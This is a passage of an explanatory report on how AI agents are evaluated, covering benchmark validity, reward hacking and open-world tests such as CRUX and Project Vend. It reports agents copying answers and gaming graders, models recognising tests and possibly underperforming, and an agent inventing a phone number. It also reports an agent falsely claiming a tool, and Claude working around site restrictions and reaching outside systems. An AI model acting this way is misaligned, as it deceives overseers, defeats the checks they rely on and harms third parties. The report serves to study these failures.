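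The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. If a horizon doubles every eight months at the smaller budget, a 60% steeper trend would double it every five months. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends partly on the token budget evaluators choose.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship between tokens and time varies considerably between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software.

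*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, measured the effect on other benchmarks. It tested six models with larger budgets than published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
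| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

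The test conditions somewhat inflate these gains. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as successful if at least one was right. In half the runs, agents also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Users seldom know the right answer in advance, so the curves show what a model can reach under favourable conditions more than what a user would get.

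### Cost and reasoning effort

Leaderboards often leave out the cost of larger budgets. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) recorded both accuracy and cost in 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, it marked the models that offered the best accuracy for a given cost. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model per token, was among them on only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among them on seven of nine, partly because few models cost less.

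The harness can matter more for cost than for accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, running GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by two points. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, so Kapoor and colleagues report token counts as well as dollars.

Their best-known finding is that raising *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it responds, produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, chance alone would produce at least 21 such comparisons about one time in five if effort made no difference. The finding is good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these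 models, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

The models date from 2025, and the high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning. In newer results from *EverydayBench*, by contrast, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at low effort and 45.5% at maximum effort, although not every increase in effort improved the score.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately from quality. Six agents with statistically tied scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed more than sevenfold in the tokens they typically used. Combining cost and quality in one score requires an exchange rate between quality and money, and on ALE-Bench a fourfold change in that rate reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

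### Comparing scores from different versions

Renewing a benchmark's tasks means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. If one model got 60% on last year's tasks and a newer one gets 55% on this year's, the newer model may be worse or the tasks may be harder. Dong and colleagues examined 57 *model cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models. Only a third of a card's agent results used the same benchmark, version and harness as the results for the developer's previous flagship model.

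Evaluators can keep some old tasks in the new version. If the newer model gets 80% on these shared tasks and the older one got 60%, the new tasks are probably harder. But the shared tasks have been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. Evaluators can also run old models on the new tasks. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half, re-running three agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model.

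If neither is possible, evaluators need a statistical link. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on one scale, using 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's overview. It assumes that a model with capability *C* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own difficulty.

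Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 73% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 150. It scores 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 160. Model Y has taken only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 160. The formula predicts that Y would score 88% on the old benchmark.

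Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to set the scale. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about its position on the scale.

A small lead on the index can look large on a test with a steep slope. GPT-6 Astra is four index points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a model scoring 50%, four more index points would raise the expected score to about 58% on the WeirdML benchmark, but to 70% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

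The boldest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this isn't true, but they chose the simplest formula to see whether it would be useful. The formula's predictions fit most of the benchmarks that had plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images.

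The link also requires enough models to have been tested on overlapping benchmarks under comparable conditions. Epoch AI controls the setup in its own tests, but results from elsewhere often use different harnesses. Contamination on one benchmark can also bias estimates made through the link. If part of model X's 73% came from leaked answers, the estimates for the new benchmark and for model Y would both be too high, although neither had a leak.

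The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates it. Saturation also makes estimates less precise. In a simplified model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points, compared with 0.75 points for a score in a more informative range.

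Open-ended scores are awkward to use in this system because the formula requires numbers between 0 and 1. A bank balance from Vending-Bench 2 would first have to be converted to a share of some maximum, such as Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the index.

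## Shortcuts that remain open to agents

The scoring rules above assume that an agent earned its points by doing the task. A model that answers exam questions has few other ways to earn them, since it sees only the question and can only write a reply. An agent may be able to open files, search the web, run programs and see how each attempt scored, and any of these can give it another way to get a high score. For example, the agent that has to speed up a database query could save the results during a practice run and return them during the timed run. The test would accurately record a short time and the data would be correct, even though the query itself was no faster.

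Agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used their web access to search for the benchmark's answers. But evaluators can't simply take away access to files and the web, because programmers also read files and look things up.

### When a score is misleading

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a benchmark as a protocol with four parts:

*P* = {*E*, *I*, *S*, *V*}.

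*E* is the environment: in the query task, the computer, the database and the tools. *I* is the information flow, meaning everything the agent can find out, including its timings. *S* is the scoring function. *V* is verification, the evidence that the agent earned its score in the intended way. An evaluator could get this evidence by changing the data between the practice run and the timed run. A protocol is *valid* if an agent cannot succeed without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

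Shao and colleagues look for three linked steps: *exposure* (the protocol leaves a shortcut within reach), *use* (the agent takes it) and a *misleading score* (the grader gives credit for the result). The shortcut doesn't make the score misleading if an agent opens a file of hidden answers but ignores them, or copies them and gets no credit. A faulty grader can also produce a misleading score when the agent takes no shortcut. On one task in WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter, stopped before writing the summary and received full marks for an empty file.

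The size of the distortion is the gap

*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended,

where *S*_exploit is the score with the shortcut and *S*_intended is the score on the same task without it. If the agent with the saved query results scores 1.0, but only 0.3 when the evaluator changes the data, *G* is 0.7.

### A sorting network that anyone can look up

One of the clearest cases comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. In one task, the agent has to find a *sorting network* for 16 values. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which swaps the values at two positions if they are in the wrong order. A network for three values can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. This turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3 and finally 1, 2, 3.

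The fewer comparators a network has, the better. With 16 values, each comparator can join any of 120 pairs of positions, so there are more than 10¹²⁴ possible lists of 60 comparators. The task is meant to test how well an agent searches this space.

The agent submitted a network with 60 comparators and received the full reward of 1.0. The network was correct but already published, and the task's metadata mentioned a known optimum of 60. The record of the run showed no search. Shao and colleagues therefore found that the answer was public, the agent reproduced it, and the grader credited it as a successful search.

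They do not give a value of *G* for this case because there is no score without the shortcut for comparison. They suggest testing agents on a new or unpublished instance instead. For example, an evaluator could forbid comparisons between certain positions, although this might also change the difficulty.

The agent had broken no rule, and an engineer who needed a sorting network would probably look one up too. The same behaviour would deserve full marks in a test of practical engineering, so the score is misleading only as a measure of search.

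### The audit of 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues looked for such chains in 2,385 records of runs from 15 benchmarks. A filter first picked out suspicious events. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then judged whether the record supported each link and had to cite the relevant lines. A final check rejected citations that didn't match the record.

The two highest rates are almost equal but measure different things. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 494 of 960 runs (51%). The judge found a misleading score in 331 of those 494 runs (67.0%). In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Only 17% of all runs succeeded without a detected shortcut. Without access to the papers, the success rate would probably be between 17% and 51%, since some agents that copied a solution might have worked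 it out themselves.

In AutoLab, 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%) had a shortcut available. This figure measures how well the designers protected the tasks, not how often agents cheated, because agents solved some of the tasks with shortcuts honestly. In one task, the environment contained the expected results of a database operation, but the agent never looked at them and wrote a genuine program.

Among the other benchmarks, the highest rate was 21.7%, for SWE-bench Verified. For that benchmark and four others, the researchers had selected runs that looked suspicious, so those five rates are poor estimates for ordinary runs. The judge found nothing in the 820 runs from five of the test sets, but four of these are internal tests at Tencent, and three of the paper's five authors are affiliated with the company. Internal tests may be cleaner because their answers aren't online, but outsiders can't check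 this.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. The agent had copied a source in 38 runs, solved the task genuinely in 12, and recalled the answer without using tools in 3, which the researchers did not count as copying. The judge caught 29 of the 38 copied runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. So 94% of the runs it flagged did involve copying, but it missed about a quarter of the copied runs, and the true rate of copying on Frontier Science may be higher than 67%.

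The 94% would not hold where copying is rare. If 5 runs in 100 involved copying, a judge with these error rates would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 16 others. But twelve genuine solutions are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, and the 820 runs without a finding suggest the rate is much lower elsewhere. The judge also agreed with all 21 human labels on another benchmark, MLS-Bench, including runs where an agent had read a hidden file without using it. The researchers report no such check for the other 13 benchmarks.

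They could calculate *G* in only five cases.

| Benchmark | What inflated the score | Where the comparison comes from | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty file | Rescoring with a validity check | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring | EdgeBench's developers | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed hidden targets | EdgeBench's developers | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench | Variables listed in causal order | A test built by the researchers | 0.621 |
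| Frontier Science | Solutions copied from papers | Runs that did not closely match the paper | 0.447 |

All five gaps are large, but they don't show how much a typical score is inflated. A faulty grader alone caused the first, researchers constructed the MLS-Bench case, and EdgeBench's developers found theirs while building the benchmark. In the Frontier Science case, which is closest to normal use, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. An agent that failed to find the paper may also have been weaker in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

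### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Shortcuts can also be less deliberate than copying an answer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

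Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", a term for getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to reward. In at least one flagrant case, a "compiler" returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But they found deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed when combined with others. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

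An honest but careless programmer would produce a gap too. If four features work alone but each has a 10% chance of failing in combination, a test that needs all four will pass only 66% of the time. *SpecBench* is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of the work than that agents try to cheat. Showing the agents more demanding tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

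Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited the code of ten popular agent benchmarks instead of the agents' runs. Their automated system, BenchJack, found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. An agent could exploit these flaws, but the audit doesn't show that the models on those leaderboards did.

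The rate at which models take shortcuts varies widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of cybersecurity tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The problem may be shrinking. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

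### Shortcuts during the run and practice before it

An agent can also have been trained on the test's environment, or on one much like it, before the run. It then needs no shortcut during the run, and nothing in the record looks wrong. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that evaluation platforms such as Harbor are also training platforms, so models may have practised on tasks very similar to the held-out ones.

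The sorting network could belong to either category. Blocking the web would have prevented the shortcut if the agent looked the network up, but not if it remembered the network from training.

Training may also teach agents to look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that do leak answers. That is plausible, but the attempts alone don't prove it, because a stuck model might look for the answer without such training.

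Benchmark makers have several defences, and most of them work better against shortcuts during the run.

A *hidden evaluator* keeps the scoring tests out of the agent's reach, which prevents direct copying, but its feedback can still leak answers. If the hidden key has 20 yes-or-no answers and the evaluator marks each one, the agent knows the whole key after one submission. If the evaluator returns only the total score, the agent can work out the key in 20 submissions by changing one answer at a time. In the EdgeBench case, an agent reconstructed hidden targets from detailed feedback over more than 400 submissions. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions or delay the scores, but this leaves less feedback for agents that are supposed to learn from it. Hiding the tests also keeps those exact tests out of the agent's earlier training, but not other material related to the task.

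*Isolation* goes further by separating the agent from the grader and removing answers, old versions of the files and unnecessary web access. It would have prevented many of the exposures in AutoLab, where hidden material and faults in the scoring accounted for 19 of the 24. It can't remove what a model has already learned. It also makes tasks less realistic, and an evaluator who wants to test web research can't block the web.

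*Randomised mechanisms* partly help against both problems. In the MLS-Bench case, the program had to work out which variables cause which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects, and relying on this order raised a program's score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes the clue. New data for every timed run would make the saved query results useless, and an unpublished variant of the sorting task would do the same to a remembered network. But randomisation helps much less against practice on tasks of the same form.

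Audits must be repeated because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. When Wang and colleagues alternated audits with repairs, the share of tasks open to exploits fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks that already kept the agent and the grader well apart, and to zero on two of those four. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a second audit found new ways around the repairs. Such audits can't reveal whether an agent has already practised on the tasks.

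### Agents that recognise a test

None of these defences stops an agent from telling a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were asked directly, so the result doesn't show whether they recognise tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

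If agents do act on a belief that they are being tested, measures of conduct become the least reliable. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, like the Claude model that considered skipping a payment to simulated customers in Vending-Bench. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

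Evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that altering models' internal sense of being in a test changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had little effect on open models' answers. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones.

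Tests of capability are more robust when the agent succeeds, because recognising the test may make it try harder but can't give it a skill it lacks. An agent that builds a working database can build one, even if it knows the work is being graded, though its success doesn't show what it will do in ordinary use. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may deliberately underperform, or become too cautious, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did when it recognised Vending-Bench 2.

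This argument holds only if the agent solved the task itself. An agent that recognises a benchmark may also be able to find its answers, so an evaluator still has to read the record of the run before counting a success as evidence of ability.

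## Single tasks in the real world

Some evaluators give an agent one or a few long tasks in real settings, such as a shop or a live website, with no answer key. People may help if the agent gets stuck. They later study the record of what it did, largely in place of scoring it, whereas evaluators of benchmarks read such records mainly to check a score. Kapoor and colleagues call these tests *open-world evaluations* and recommend them alongside benchmarks, which they think can both overstate and understate what agents can do.

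They give five loose criteria. The task takes place in a real setting instead of a sealed copy of one, would take a person days or weeks, and stands alone or belongs to a very small set. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle, and the evaluators judge the run mainly by the log of the agent's actions instead of an average score.

No single criterion separates open-world evaluations from benchmarks, so some cases are borderline. Claude Plays Pokémon ran in a sealed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it as an open-world evaluation because it was one very long task with some human help. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, to be graded by human experts, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. But published results often come from a version graded by a language model, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

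### An app in the App Store

In April 2026 Kapoor and colleagues launched CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers plan to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code. The team was more interested in the rest of the job, such as signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

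The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that supports long tasks. It had extensive control of a virtual Mac and access to email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The team told it that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two dry runs exposed faults in the harness before the real attempt.

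The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish its privacy policy and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four times the cause was Apple's requirements or the team's setup, including a crash of the harness and a login that Apple doesn't let software confirm. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find credentials that the team had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form without asking anyone. The app passed review anyway, and the team discovered the error only later. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

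The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checking to subagents and began using shorter memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days of checking at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

Kapoor and colleagues treat the result as an early warning. A spammer would need to do the setup only once and could then submit thousands of apps cheaply, so the team informed Apple four weeks before publishing. The run provides little evidence of how an agent handles rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

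### Repeating unpublished research

The second CRUX experiment went much worse for the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe what they call *shadow evaluations*. They took one research question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days to write their own paper answering it. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The people who had spent months on the same questions graded the agents' papers.

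Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Twelve of the project's collaborators had estimated beforehand how likely the agents were to get at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

The logs suggest that those two numbers reflect specific problems rather than a general weakness at research. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their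 claims, and neither started again. Both spent less than half of the budget for model use.

The engineering, however, went well. The agents repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering errors had expected the agents to get stuck on ones they could not resolve.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to deliver a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced the design and the interpretation. To check whether the harness had caused the poor results, they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. The resulting paper also lacked a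 new contribution and relied on weak experiments. But this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, so agents do not always leave money unspent.

The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its results may not hold for them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls the findings tentative and plans to repeat such evaluations with new models.

### A simulated shop and a real one

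Project Vend provides a rare comparison between a simulation and its real counterpart. In the simulation, Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money than the one human player. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, some of which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack.

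Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their cost, and that it went through an identity crisis. The simulation could not have revealed the discount problem, because it modeled customers with a formula that responded to prices and did not include requests for discounts.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the same weakness across seven real machines at AI and related companies. The machines served more than 500 people and took over $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs' staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "happy hour" and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It eventually asked Andon Labs for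 guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders.

An agent's final balance also would not have shown that it made false statements. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When an employee questioned this, it invented a name for the tool and a list of its inputs.

These customers were unusually difficult, because staff at AI companies enjoy fooling an agent and most sites saw several attempts a day. An ordinary shop would probably lose less, but a human shopkeeper would have refused to sell a car for a dollar even to these customers.

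The simulation was a better guide to how agents react under stress. In Vending-Bench, agents had treated a late delivery as a catastrophe. In one real deployment, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could process, and the staff responded slowly. The business's AI "CEO" wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its task list with meaningless entries.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and loss-making weeks became rare. But Wall Street Journal staff who tested the agent adversarially still persuaded it to give everything away.

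The improvement is real, but its cause is unclear. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that there was no clear division between the phases and that the company kept changing the system throughout. The new models arrived along with new tools and locations, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. By April 2026 Andon Labs had begun a third phase, in which an agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and can hire human employees.

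### Pokémon and the AI Village

On the Claude Plays Pokémon stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges, a clear improvement, but it also spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. According to Kapoor and colleagues, most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. The badge count measured how far the model got but left out its failure to notice when an approach wasn't working, which viewers could see.

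A natural score for the AI Village's charity fundraiser would be the amount raised, but the logs record more worrying behaviour. In some experiments, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. They also invented facts, misjudged their own progress and repeated unproductive steps, although agents from late 2025 did noticeably better. In a later experiment, agents had to train a model, and poor choice of data was a main cause of failure, as in the two rejected papers.

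### How much can one run prove?

A single success is good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of how often it happens, because an agent with only a 5% chance of publishing an app could still succeed on its first attempt. Failures are harder to interpret. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail twice in a row in a quarter of cases, so two rejected papers could be bad luck. The CRUX result is more convincing because similar mistakes recurred across the runs, including the one with a different model.

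Open-world evaluations involve too few runs to rank models reliably, because results vary randomly. Conditions also change between attempts. Apple may revise its rules, and an agent that repeats the app task next year may find logs of the first attempt online. Shadow evaluations avoid leaked answers by using unpublished work, but only until that work is published.

When people help an agent, it can also be hard to say who deserves the credit. When the app-building agent got stuck over its credentials, a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent then found a stored key that solved the problem. In a more extreme case, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators had coding agents train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both failed and faked solutions when working alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor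 and colleagues therefore recommend recording when, why and how people step in.

Single real-world tasks also require evaluators to specify what they are measuring. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the traditional beginner's program. The result is impressive as a demonstration of long, coherent work, but much less so as a demonstration of making software that people can use.

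Faults in the harness can look like faults in the model. In the research experiment, a bug in OpenClaw forced a restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, since the two papers were about equally poor. Live systems are also hard to control. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tested agents inside a working scientific service. The agents got around an experimental restriction while pursuing their tasks, and an effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from outside the agents' control.

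Evaluators can correct some of these errors from the logs, but the logs may be too long to read. The log of one long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million of them. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of the research experiment, and says such an analysis can never be considered complete. It releases its logs so that others can look for what it missed. *Transect* (2026), which presents software for following long runs, uses those logs as its case study.

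Automated searches can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later realised that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

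### Harm to outsiders

In those incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected it to the internet, which let it gain access to outside companies' systems. Careful configuration doesn't remove the risk if live access is part of the test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

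The most relevant cases for open-world evaluations are more ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact, and it notified every agency involved.

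The persistence behind such actions is part of what evaluators hope to see. During the dry runs for the App Store task, some commands stalled because the Mac was waiting for permission, so the agent took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it. This was resourceful on a machine that the team had handed over for the purpose, but getting past a similar obstacle on a stranger's website could be a violation.

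Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company could still test agents on copies of websites or in simulated shops, but these lack real people, such as App Store reviewers or employees requesting products. The suspension did not apply to outside groups such as CRUX, but they face the same problem, usually with fewer staff to watch their agents.

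One solution is to involve only people who have agreed to take part. The graders of the research papers had volunteered, and Project Vend's customers knew they were dealing with an AI. This protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since willing participants may behave differently from other people. The office staff, for example, kept trying to trick the agents.

If an agent has to contact strangers, an evaluator can watch it in real time or require a person to approve its messages. Kapoor and colleagues plan to add more monitoring after their daily checks missed the invented phone number. Approval makes the agent slower and less autonomous, but evaluators can still see what it would have done. One of Andon Labs' vending machine agents believed a customer who claimed to have a million dollars to spend, and wrote to MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms.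 A human reviewer stopped the email, so Andon Labs learned about the agent's poor judgement without bothering anyone at MIT.

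## What these tests measure that leaderboards do not

Testing an agent by having it run a shop or publish an app costs far more than marking a list of answers, and so do many simulations and tournaments. The expense makes sense only if these tests reveal something about the agent that an ordinary leaderboard does not. The argument that they do goes like this:

1. Agents at work need certain abilities, such as asking about missing details, remembering last week's events and recovering from mistakes.
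2. A model can do well on static benchmarks without these abilities.
3. It can't do well on dynamic benchmarks without them.
4. Dynamic scores therefore contain information that static scores lack.

A dynamic benchmark can test skills that a static one does not without helping anyone choose a model. A practical driving test requires skills that a written test does not, but if exactly the same people passed both, an examiner could drop the practical test and license the same drivers. Likewise, if the models that recover best from mistakes also do best on exam questions, the exam scores are enough to choose between them. A dynamic score helps only if models with similar static scores get different dynamic ones, and the difference matters for the work they will do.

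The underlying issue is *construct validity*, or how well a score reflects the ability the test's makers say it measures. Validity is hard to judge for agents because one score combines many abilities. An agent that books the wrong flight may have misread the fares, failed to ask for the date, or asked and then forgotten the answer.

### Work without people or a past

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, τ-bench's lead author, argues that the usual way of testing AI differs from real work in basic respects. Yao thinks developers now have a general recipe for raising scores: train a model on huge amounts of text, make it larger, and let it reason before it acts. A researcher's specialised method might improve a score by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30% without targeting the task. Models therefore solve new, harder benchmarks more and more quickly. By April 2025, when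 Yao wrote the essay, AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on university entrance exams, but it had changed the economy very little. Yao calls this the "utility problem" and blames two habits of evaluators.

Leaderboards leave people out of the test. The agent receives a task, works alone and gets a score, whereas customers usually exchange several messages with customer service before their problem is solved. Leaderboards also treat tasks as independent. An evaluator might, for example, run 500 tasks separately and average the results. A software engineer at Google gets better at fixing a program as she becomes familiar with it, but an agent tested this way starts afresh on each fault, even when many are in the same program.

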